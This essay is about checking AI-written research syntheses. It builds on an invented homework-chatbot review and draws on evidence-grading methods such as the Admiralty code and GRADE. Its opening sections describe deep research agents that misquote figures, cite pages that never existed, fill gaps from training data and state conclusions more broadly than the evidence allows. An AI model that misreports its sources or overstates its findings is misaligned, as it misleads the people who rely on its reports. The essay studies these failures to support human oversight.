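# Overseeing AI research syntheses by separating source quality from inferential quality

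## What can go wrong in an AI-written research synthesis

A research synthesis draws conclusions from many existing studies or documents. Examples include systematic reviews of medical trials and survey articles in computer science, and a good one takes weeks or months to write. Since 2024, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and others have offered AI systems, known as deep research agents, that produce reports of the same form in minutes. These agents search for sources, read them and write a long cited report with little human help. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user supplies a task and some background, then leaves the agent to work without further input until it delivers the report.

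The overseer is the person who has to decide whether to rely on the synthesis. She did not watch the searches and has not read the sources, so she has only the text and its links. The sources may be weak, the agent may have left out important ones or misreported the ones it used, and the conclusions may go beyond the evidence.

### Four faults in one invented review

We will return to the following invented example. An official in an education ministry has to decide whether schools should buy a chatbot that comments on pupils' homework. She asks a deep research agent, and half an hour later she has a review with 200 cited claims. It concludes that chatbot feedback on homework raises exam scores. The review has four problems.

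One of the cited studies followed a single group of pupils, with no comparison group, and found that their scores rose over a term in which they used the chatbot. Pupils tend to improve over a term of lessons anyway, so the rise is weak evidence that the chatbot helped. The researchers still credited the chatbot, and the agent reported their finding accurately but gave it a lot of weight. This is a fault of source quality, which is how far a source deserves belief on the point the review uses it for. The same study might be a good source on a different point, such as how often pupils opened the chatbot.

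Two trials that compared pupils with and without the chatbot found no effect. Both appeared in subscription journals, and neither is in the review. Selection refers to which of the relevant sources the agent found and used. The selection here is biased because the missing trials' results conflict with those of the included studies. If the results had matched, leaving the trials out would have made little difference to the official.

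Another study measured an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, but the review reports it as 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the true effect moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and the false one to about the 66th. This is a failure of citation faithfulness, which means that the cited source contains what the review attributes to it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, includes a real case. A report said that a British competition inquiry into Amazon ended in February 2024, but it linked to the government's page on the inquiry, which gives the date as 3 November.

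A claim can be true without being faithful to its cited source. In the same test, a report gave the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys as $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but linked to a page that had never existed. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing deep research reports, an AI grader therefore gives two verdicts on each claim, one on the original citation and one on the fact.

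The remaining fault is in the homework review's conclusion. The body of the review correctly reports that a study of university students found a gain, but the concluding sentence links to no source and claims the gain for all pupils, including eight-year-olds. Inferential quality is whether the conclusions follow from the sources, at the stated strength and scope, assuming the sources are correct. One way to fail at it is smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more decisively or more broadly than the mixed evidence allows.

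Misreporting a source can be hard to distinguish from drawing too strong a conclusion from it. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short 1980 letter, which stated that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. The letter has more than 1,700 citations, many of which use it to support the claim that opioids are not addictive. An author who writes that the letter found opioids safe for use at home has misreported it, while one who mentions the hospital setting and then concludes that opioids are safe at home has cited it faithfully but reasoned badly.

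Suppose the official opens every link in the homework review and checks whether the page matches the sentence that cites it. The before-and-after study matches, and so does the study of university students in the place where the review cites it. The two missing trials have no links to open. She will catch the 0.4 if she reads past the abstract to the table of results and notices a decimal point. She therefore finds at most one of the four faults, and after she corrects it, every citation is faithful but the conclusion is still unsound. She might also notice that a study had no comparison group, but then she is judging the study's methods, not checking a link.

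### Where the faults get in

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) model a deep research agent as a system that can only run a web search, fetch a page, or stop. It repeats a loop of planning, searching, reading and updating until it has enough to write from. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, find that otherwise quite different systems have converged on this loop. Some products divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's engineering account of Claude's research feature, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes a lead agent that plans the work and combines the results, subagents that search in parallel, and a separate agent that adds the citations.

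The agent first plans its research by breaking the question into smaller ones, and it is unlikely to find anything that none of them covers. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave its subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one of them researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes plans that silently drop a condition of the request, such as the word "full-time" in a job search. If the plan for the homework review were to find out how chatbots help and which pupils gain most, it would bias the selection of studies before the first search, because neither question leads to trials that found no effect.

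A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent picks which pages to open, which is where weak sources get in. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms (sites built to rank well in search engines) over authoritative sources further down the list, such as academic PDFs. The agent also has to decide when to stop. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes survey articles in computer science, has an unusually explicit rule: a model works down the ranked candidates 100 at a time and stops after two batches in a row in which fewer than 4% of the papers are relevant. Relevant work further down is left out unless a later check finds it.

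An AI agent may also fail to read the sources it finds. Some sites block automated visitors with a CAPTCHA or refuse them outright. Paywalls also block access, which is one plausible reason the two trials were missing from the homework review. Yu and colleagues also describe search agents that never open the page and work from the search snippet. Snippets seldom include a study's design, so an agent that relies on them can't easily judge the source and may well misreport it.

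Next the agent takes notes, because a model can process only so much text at once. In the open-source systems that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a searcher compresses the web pages, a researcher writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The component that writes the sentence about a study may therefore never have received the full study, and a 0.04 can become a 0.4 at any of these handovers. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can change.

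The agent turns findings about university students into a claim about all pupils when it combines its notes. It can also fail to select the right evidence at this step. Zhan and colleagues describe agents that retrieve relevant evidence and then don't use it, so an agent could open one of the null trials, summarise it, and still leave it out of the synthesis. When sources conflict, an agent may skip the cross-checking and rely on whichever source came up early or prominently, according to Yu and colleagues.

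When the agent writes the report, it needs text for every heading in its outline. Yu and colleagues observe that when the evidence runs short, the agent may fill the gap with what the model absorbed in training instead of anything it retrieved. In Anthropic's system, a citation agent adds references to the report after the research is over. A reference added this way points to a document that seems to fit the sentence, which may not be the document the sentence came from.

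Early errors tend to survive the later steps. Zhang and colleagues note that agents mostly accept their inputs and rarely recheck the output of earlier tasks, so they built explicit rounds of mutual review into SurveyWeave. Zhan and colleagues have a separate category for errors that compound, in which a step is reasonable in itself but relies on something the agent made up earlier.

The official has only the finished text, so she needs to know where to look for a failure, whether in a study's methods, in the literature outside the review, at the cited passage, or at the step from findings to conclusion. Anthropic's grading rubric comes fairly close to this division, with separate criteria for source quality, completeness and citation accuracy, but it has no criterion for whether the conclusion follows. Engineers often sort these failures by stage instead. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful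 Deep Research Agents?* (2025), for instance, places reasoning failures mainly at the start of a run and retrieval failures in the middle. That helps someone who wants to repair the agent, but it is less useful to the official, because the two trials could have disappeared at almost any step and the review would look the same.

### The cost of checking

Looking in all those places takes more work as the text gets longer. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research agents, reports that across 144 tasks, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research averaged about 5,300 words per report and Perplexity's system about 9,000. Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, writes shorter reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words, but *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) reports that they typically contain about 75 in-text citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and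 colleagues, 2026) found that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements.

The time needed to check a claim varies widely. In the user study for *Scrutinizer* (2020), a tool for checking claims against data, experts working by hand with their usual spreadsheets and databases checked an average of seven claims in 20 minutes, or a little under three minutes each. At that rate, the 200 claims in the homework review would take nine and a half hours. This is the low end of the range, since the experts had the data in front of them. Huang and colleagues had their experts test claims against the wider scientific literature, which took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including repeat audits. A single hard claim could take hours. At 25 minutes per claim, checking the homework review would take about 85 hours, or two working weeks, while the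 agent took half an hour to write it.

Dividing the checking among several people helps less than one would hope. Huang and colleagues found that even a slight mismatch of expertise made checkers slower and less reliable. For example, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on how such models retrieve documents. Checkers also became less attentive over long sessions.

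People who read papers professionally already save time by checking only some citations. The 12 peer reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed did this, and they ranked citation checking below other parts of a review. The average number of citations in a paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from about 15 in the 1980s to more than 80 in 2024. Other readers may check even less. Most participants in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment on how AI search tools display their sources, did not click through to any source. Time remains a problem even with better displays. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims to their evidence, on tasks of around twenty minutes, and more than half the participants named time as an obstacle to using it properly.

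### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) describe making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) describe supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns scarce human time, and the second concerns insufficient human ability. Both problems apply to the official, who doesn't have two weeks to spare or training in educational statistics.

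Most proposals for overseeing AI replace a hard judgment with an easier one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim as reducing supervision on hard problems to supervision on problems that people can handle. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main candidates. In debate, AI agents argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling delegates part of the judging to trained evaluator models, under ultimate human control. Process supervision grades the intermediate steps of reasoning as well as the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead emphasises less capable AI systems overseeing more capable ones. None of these methods was designed specifically for literature reviews, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.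 Judging the parts of a synthesis separately is a modest proposal of the same type, because the official may be able to tell whether a study had a comparison group even though she cannot tell whether the review is right.

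## Judging the source and judging the inference

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Suppose someone argues that every chatbot that comments on homework raises exam scores, that this chatbot comments on homework, and that it will therefore raise exam scores. The argument is valid, but it is unsound if even one such chatbot doesn't raise scores. Now suppose someone argues that eight-year-olds will gain from the chatbot because university students did. The premise may well be true, but the argument is invalid, because feedback that helps university students could still do nothing for children. An argument with a false premise and an invalid inference can still reach a true conclusion by luck, so a correct conclusion doesn't prove that the evidence or the reasoning was good.

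Strict validity is too demanding for a literature review. No number of trials guarantees a gain at the next school, so almost every review of empirical studies, careful or reckless, is strictly invalid. Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in ordinary language, uses looser tests. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Trudy Govier's *A Practical Study of Argument* (1985) has almost the same list, with "good grounds" in place of sufficiency. A premise is acceptable if the reader has good reason to believe it, which is a weaker requirement than truth and closer to what the education official could establish. It is relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion at all. The premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to the conclusion as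 worded.

Acceptability covers both source quality and citation faithfulness. The official can accept that a study found a gain of 0.4 only if the study contains that figure and is credible. Relevance and sufficiency belong mostly to inferential quality. Sufficiency depends heavily on how the claim is worded. The study of university students might be enough to support "chatbot feedback can help some older students" but nowhere near enough to support a claim about "all pupils". Probability theory, unlike these tests, gives a way to calculate how much a doubtful source should reduce the weight of an otherwise strong finding.

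### What a doubtful report is worth

Let H be a hypothesis, for example that chatbot feedback raises exam scores, and let E be a piece of evidence, such as a finding that it raised scores at one school. The likelihood ratio of E is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. Multiplying the odds on H by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

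The official never observes E. She has only a source's report of it, so she must reason from the report to E and then from E to H. David Schum, who spent much of his career on the theory of evidence, called this cascaded inference. Edgar Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, a report for the US Army Research Institute, sets out the calculation and cites a 1971 article by Schum and DuCharme. It needs four probabilities:

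- a, the probability of E if H is true
- b, the probability of E if H is false
- h, the probability that the source reports E when E is true
- f, the probability that the source reports E when E is false

The source can come to report E in two ways. Either E is true and the source reports it, or E is false and the source reports it anyway. If H is true, these have probabilities ha and f(1 − a), so the report has probability ha + f(1 − a). If H is false, b replaces a. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore

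[ha + f(1 − a)] / [hb + f(1 − b)]

The table gives some values.

| Case | a | b | h | f | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, perfect source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Strong evidence, poor source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.27 |
| Weak evidence, perfect source | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Strong evidence, source that misses a lot but rarely invents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 3.56 |

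Someone who starts at even odds ends up 80% confident in H with a ratio of 4, and 56% confident with a ratio of 1.27. The last row shows why a single figure for reliability can mislead. That source misses as much as the poor one, but its reports are nearly as strong as evidence as a perfect source's, because it rarely reports something false.

The two cases at 1.27 are equally weak but need different remedies. Where the source is poor, replacing it with a perfect one raises the ratio to 4. Looking for more telling evidence from the same source would help very little, because a report's ratio cannot exceed h/f, which is 1.5 here. Where the source is already perfect, the official needs evidence that bears more closely on her question. If a checker gave her only an overall score of 1.27, she would not know whether to look for a better study of the same thing or an equally good study of something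 else.

An AI-written review adds another link to the chain, because the official reads the agent's report of the study's report. Suppose the study and the agent each report a finding 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The ratio of 4 falls to 2.85 after the study and to 2.25 after the agent.

The formula holds only if the report depends on H only through E, an assumption that Johnson states. That assumption can fail when a source has a stake in the answer. Suppose the chatbot's maker reports a gain at one school, with a, b and h at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. If the firm would report a false gain 10% of the time whether or not the product works in general, the ratio is 2.85. But a firm with a failing product has more reason to misreport its results. If it would report a false gain 10% of the time when the product works and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio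 drops to 1.48. In that case, nobody can rate the source properly without considering the conclusion.

People are poor at this arithmetic. Johnson tested 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters. Each problem showed two urns with mirrored contents, such as 95 red and 5 blue balls in one and 5 red and 95 blue in the other. The men were asked to suppose that a coin toss had picked one urn and an agent had reported the colours of balls drawn from it. The agent told the truth a stated share of the time, from 60% to 100%, and did not know which urn the balls came from, so the assumption above held by design. The men said which urn was more likely and gave odds.

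The men picked the less likely urn only once in 1,320 problems, but the odds they gave were much less accurate. Their odds were generally too cautious when the agent was perfectly truthful, and became too high relative to the correct odds as the agent became less truthful. Of the 21 men whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they had worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied by the agent's reliability. If a 60% reliable agent reports one red ball from the urns above, that rule gives odds of 19 × 0.6, or 11.4 to 1. The correct odds are 1.44 to 1, because the ball may have been blue and the agent may have lied. A version of this rule accounted for 67% of the variation in the men's odds, against about 10% for the correct calculation.

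The error is largest for striking evidence from poor sources. When the agent is 60% reliable, a ratio of 19 should fall to 1.44 and a ratio of 3 to 1.22, so the stronger evidence loses most of its advantage. Drawing balls from urns is very different from reviewing literature, and Johnson wanted the result tested on more realistic tasks. Still, the men responded to both the strength of the evidence and the reliability of the agent, and made their errors when combining the two. This is a reason to collect the judgments separately and combine them by an explicit rule, and Johnson proposed having a computer combine them.

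### The argument for separate judgments

The argument for asking an overseer to judge sources and inferences separately rests on three premises: faults in sources and faults in inferences are exposed by different evidence, suit different checkers, and need different repairs.

The premise about evidence is mostly right. The official has to read about the design of the before-and-after study in the homework review to see that it had no comparison group. But she can see that the conclusion stretches from university students to all pupils by comparing two sentences in the review. The two checks overlap somewhat, because if the body of the review had left out that the students were at university, she would have had to go to the source to see the overreach.

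It is less clear that the two kinds of fault call for different checkers. A statistician can criticise a trial's design without knowing anything about chatbots, and an attentive reader with no training can notice that "all pupils" appears only in the last sentence. But judging whether a result from university students carries over to eight-year-olds requires knowing how children learn, and that knowledge can be as specialised as anything in the methods section. An organisation that gave all the source checks to experts and all the inference checks to generalists would catch careless wording but miss some of the worst errors.

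The repairs differ. The official can replace a weak study or give it less weight, correct a misquoted number, and narrow a conclusion that goes too far. Even if narrowing the conclusion could fix nearly everything, as one might object, she would still have to judge the source. She could write "one study without a comparison group reported a gain", which the weak study justifies, but only if she knows that the comparison group is missing. A caveat about pupils' ages would not fix the problem. She also has to judge the inference again after replacing a source, because a conclusion that followed from the old source may not follow from the new one.

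### Where the line is hard to draw

How good a source is depends on the claim. In the formula, h and f describe a source reporting one kind of evidence, and the same source may have quite different values for another kind. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, suggested that armies might keep separate reliability ratings for each category of information that a frequently used source provides. For a literature review, this means rating each source separately for every claim it is used to support, which is much more work than rating each source once.

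It also means that whether a fault lies in the source or the inference depends on how the claim is worded. Let E be the claim that the chatbot raised scores at the school in the before-and-after study. Pupils improve over a term anyway, so a study of this kind would nearly always report success. Suppose h is 0.95 and f is 0.85, with a and b at 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 1.07, and the fault is in the source. Now let E be only the claim that scores rose over the term. The study measured that directly, so h is 1 and f is 0. But scores would have risen almost as often with a useless chatbot, so a is 0.93 and b is 0.87. The ratio is again 1.07, but the fault is now in the inference.

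The overseer can separate the two judgments only after deciding what finding the review takes from the source. The natural convention is to use the finding as the review attributes it to the source. The homework review cites the study as showing that the chatbot raised scores, so the review's fault is one of source quality. If the agent had written only that scores rose, and then concluded that the chatbot works, the fault would have been in the inference. Two checkers who don't first settle what the finding is can agree about what is wrong with a review and still classify the fault differently.

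A surprising claim is also evidence about its source. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a source is careful, meaning that it reports 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Otherwise, the source is careless and reports half of all claims, true or false. The source then reports a claim she had thought 1% likely. A careful source would report this claim about 6% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, so her confidence that the source is careful falls to 32%. If she had thought the claim 50% likely, her confidence in the source would have stayed at 80%.

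A judgment about a study's content can properly change a judgment about the source, and a rule that forbids this discards information. But a reader who marks a study down for its odd result, and then doubts the result because the study scored badly, has counted the same evidence twice. She may also have marked it down simply because she dislikes the result. One precaution is to rate the methods before reading the findings, and to record any later change of mind as a separate step.

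Selective citation doesn't fit under either source quality or inferential quality. Suppose a single trial of the chatbot would show a gain with probability 0.8 if the chatbot works and 0.2 if it doesn't. A gain in one trial picked in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 4. But suppose the agent looks through ten independent trials and cites one that shows a gain if any does. It will almost certainly find one if the chatbot works, and it still has an 89% chance of finding one if the chatbot doesn't. The citation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, even though the trial is excellent and the agent quoted it correctly.

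A logician could treat this as a false premise, by adding to the review the unstated assumption that the cited studies represent the rest, or as a failure of sufficiency. Neither label helps the official much, because she won't find the missing trials by examining the cited sources or rereading the argument. She needs to judge the search separately. She also needs to judge citation faithfulness separately, since a misquoted number is the agent's error and a different source would not fix it. The distinction between source and inference is sound, but a form with only those two boxes would omit two of the four faults in the homework review.

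### The Admiralty code

All of this assumes that people can keep such judgments apart when someone asks them to. The longest experience of asking comes from military intelligence. British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Each incoming report gets a letter for the source and a number for the information. These are the labels that the US Army used in the 1970s:

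| Reliability of the source | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

NATO rates a probably true report from a fairly reliable source as C2, where the C is for the source's reliability and the 2 is for the information's "credibility". Its instructions, in a copy submitted by Valentina Dragos, require raters to consider the two independently. A 5 is for information that contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with a target's established behaviour, and a 6 is for new information that raters cannot compare with any known behaviour. A true but startling report therefore starts with a bad number, however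 good its source.

Both of the code's scales concern whether E is true. According to Samet, the Army's manual defined accuracy as how likely the reported fact is to be true, given everything else that is known. Neither scale covers the step from E to H, so the code only resembles a separation of source from inference. A report that three trucks crossed a bridge could be rated A1 and still be poor evidence that an attack is coming. Experiments with the code are therefore only indirect evidence on whether an overseer can judge sources and inferences separately, but they do show what happens when an institution tells people to rate two related things as if they were unrelated.

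People usually rate a source and its information the same. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) collected the ratings on reports from an Army field exercise, and Samet summarises their results. In 87% of cases the letter and the number matched in rank, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74% of all ratings. The matches suggest, but don't prove, that the officers were making one judgment and writing it down twice. With so many Bs and 2s, completely independent ratings would have matched more than half the time. Good sources also tend to supply true information, so honest ratings ought to be correlated. The 74% may be more worrying, because a rating that most reports receive does little to help anyone choose between them.

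In a follow-on study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course departed from the school's official answer about one time in seven for reliability and about half the time for accuracy. A flow chart of simple questions meant to lead them to the right rating made no difference. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, cite a 1978 study by Miron, Patten and Halpin as evidence that raters may use the source as a cue to the credibility of the information, but not the reverse.

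Samet studied how readers use the ratings. His subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence, 21 of whom had used the scales before. In one paper task, two reports predicted attacks on different camps, and the captains chose the likelier attack from the ratings alone. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better source rating and the other had the better accuracy rating, for example A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better accuracy rating 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second, two weeks later.

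They also estimated the probability of an attack under each combination of ratings. The average was 96% for A1, 75% for E1, 38% for A5 and 14% for E5. On average, each step down the accuracy scale lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points, and each step down the reliability scale lowered it by about 7. The captains used both ratings, but gave reliability about half as much weight as accuracy. This may be reasonable, because if the accuracy rating already reflects everything known, including the source, the reliability rating adds little.

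Another task tested whether the captains considered the scales independent. Samet gave them one rating and asked for the probability of each possible value of the other. Ten of the 37 answered as the manual implied they should, treating the letter as no guide to the number. The other 27 expected the two ratings to match. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

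The captains also disagreed about what the labels meant. Both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" meant anything from a 40% to an 80% chance that the report was true. The captains agreed more closely on how to rank the combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains. But Kelly and colleagues describe a comparison of each captain's camp choices with that captain's probability estimates, in which about a third of the cases were ambiguous or contradictory.

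Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two ratings with a single probability that the report is true, and 21 of the 37 captains also preferred a single scale. This is the most direct challenge to separate judgments in the early research, and it is persuasive for someone who only has to decide whether to believe a report. But Samet would still have kept a running record of each source's reliability, to help manage the collection of intelligence. Someone deciding which sources to use again needs to know how reliable they are, and the probability that one report is true doesn't show that. The official is in both positions, because she has to decide whether to believe the review and what to do about it if she doesn't.

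Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw only a pair of ratings, such as A5 or E1, and no report. They scored information with those ratings from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use it. Better ratings on either scale raised all four scores. The researchers also compared information from a good source with poor credibility against information from a poor source with good credibility. Analysts favoured the better source for trustworthiness in all three comparisons, but for accuracy they favoured better credibility in one comparison and neither side in the other two. The public's scores followed a similar but less consistent pattern.

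The analysts therefore did not share the captains' strong preference for the number over the letter. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the captains' task, which included a plausible piece of intelligence about an attack, may explain the difference. When asked how trustworthy the information was, people answered largely by looking at the source. An overseer who is asked on a form how trustworthy a review's claim is will probably judge the source too, even if the form's designer wanted a judgment of the claim.

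It is still unclear whether conflicting ratings make people less consistent. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported that analysts repeated their own judgments more closely when the letter and number ratings agreed. Kelly and colleagues noticed that the formula used to measure consistency favoured extreme scores, which matching ratings such as A1 and E5 tend to get. With a different formula, people in both the new experiments and the old data were most consistent when the ratings differed moderately. Comparisons that held extremity constant gave mixed results. On this evidence, disagreement between two separate ratings is no reason to avoid collecting them.

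Researchers have proposed several replacements for the code. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that existing methods hide the subjectivity of the ratings instead of guiding it, and they would replace rigid all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. Kelly and colleagues also mention a grid by Icard, which classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Each of the nine cells is described in words, so a dishonest source with true content has its own description instead of an awkward pair of codes. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) keeps two dimensions but no longer treats them as equal and unrelated. Its formal model starts with the credibility of the information as the main rating, then raises or lowers it according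 to the reliability of the source. This is close to the probability calculation above, in which a source matters through its effect on the belief that E is true.

### Marking judgments: Directive 203

US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for written intelligence analysis, comes closer to separating source from inference. The version of 2 January 2015 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and argue clearly and logically. The Admiralty code attaches two grades to a single report, while the directive applies to the finished analysis, where a reader should be able to tell which sentences rest on a source and which are the analyst's own.

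*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, named after the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, examines whether the directive can measure how well a report reasons. It starts with what it calls constrained problems, which have a standard of correctness and descriptions that contain all the information needed to solve them. These problems isolate inference well because nobody has to search for sources, so a missing source can't cause a wrong answer. They are also less realistic, since the official's problem isn't constrained in this way.

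Applying the standards consistently is difficult. Even after training and calibration, individual raters agreed poorly on hypothetical cases, and a dependable score required averaging at least three raters. Kelly and colleagues also criticise the Office for advising analysts to assign probability and confidence independently. An analyst who gives an event a 99% chance has almost no room for a higher estimate, so it makes little sense to add that her confidence is low. The instructions for the Admiralty code made the same mistake by telling users to rate two quantities independently when each constrains the other. An overseer can judge the source and the inference separately while recognising that the two judgments are related.

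The marking rule is easier to follow than the grading, and it would have helped with the homework review. The agent would have had to label the final sentence, about all pupils, as its own judgment. The official would then have known that the sentence had no source to check, and that she had to compare it with the findings in the body of the review.

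## What GRADE and other evidence-grading systems keep apart

The most widely used system for grading evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which comes from medicine. An informal group of researchers began developing it in 2000, and more than 120 organisations now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. One of them is Cochrane, an international network whose members write systematic reviews of health care. In a systematic review, the reviewers decide in advance how to search for studies, which ones to include and how to assess them.

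An officer using the Admiralty code grades one report at a time. A GRADE rater gives a single rating, called the certainty of evidence, to all the evidence on one outcome, such as deaths or exam scores. The GRADE Working Group defines this as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. A rater can therefore be highly certain that a drug saves lives or that it does almost nothing.

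### How a GRADE rating works

Each outcome gets its own rating, because the same studies can measure one thing well and another badly. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. The certainty was high that the stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins, moderate for clots in veins near the skin, and low for swelling. The trials measured swelling on an unvalidated scale, and the people measuring it knew who had worn the stockings.

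The starting level depends on the design of the studies. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, because random assignment means the groups should differ at the outset only by chance. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because people who receive a treatment may differ in other ways from people who don't. Raters who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, may start that evidence at high too, but they should then nearly always lower it two levels, to low, for the lack of randomisation.

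Raters next consider five reasons to lower the level:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how the researchers designed or ran the studies could have distorted the results. For example, many participants may have dropped out.
- Inconsistency: the results differ widely between studies and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies looked at different people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes from the ones in the question.
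- Imprecision: there is too little data to rule out a substantially different effect.
- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results have probably gone unpublished.

The levels are high, moderate, low and very low. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious problem lowers it by two.

Raters can also raise the level for three reasons, which they apply mostly to non-randomised studies. The first is a large effect. In *Core GRADE 4*, part of a series on the essentials of the method, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest considering one level up if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk fivefold. The odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which justifies one level. The second reason is that larger doses have larger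 effects, although this can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The third is that any bias left in the studies would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

The final certainty level determines how strongly a review's authors may word their conclusion. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, lists the standard phrases. At high certainty a treatment "reduces" a risk, at moderate certainty it "probably reduces" it, and at low certainty it "may reduce" it. At very low certainty the effects are "very uncertain". This directly counters smoothing, because authors who rate the evidence as low certainty must keep the "may".

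### Grading the homework review

Suppose a methodologist at the education ministry grades the evidence on exam scores using only the information in the AI-written review. Suppose also that the study with the misquoted effect, which took place in secondary schools, and the study of university students were both randomised trials with 800 participants each. The review gives their effects as 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, respectively.

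She first chooses a threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a choice between zero and the minimal important difference, the smallest change that matters to the people affected. She takes 0.1 standard deviations as the smallest gain worth having.

The two trials start at high certainty. The before-and-after study would start at low and, because it has no comparison group, would almost certainly fall to very low. Guyatt and colleagues turn to non-randomised studies only when there are no trials or the trials give low or very low certainty, so she sets this study aside.

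She then goes through the five reasons:

- Risk of bias: few participants dropped out of either trial, and the examiners did not know who had used the chatbot. She takes nothing off.
- Inconsistency: 0.4 and 0.3 are close together. She takes nothing off.
- Indirectness: half the evidence comes from university students and half from teenagers, but the conclusion covers eight-year-olds. She takes off one level.
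- Imprecision: the trials are the same size, so the combined estimate is their average, 0.35. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.25 to 0.45. All of that is above 0.1, and she takes nothing off.
- Publication bias: this is hard to detect with two trials, since the usual statistical tests need at least ten. A set of small trials paid for by the manufacturer would be suspicious, but suppose a charity funded both of these. She takes nothing off.

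The rating is moderate, so the methodologist tells the official that chatbot feedback probably raises exam scores.

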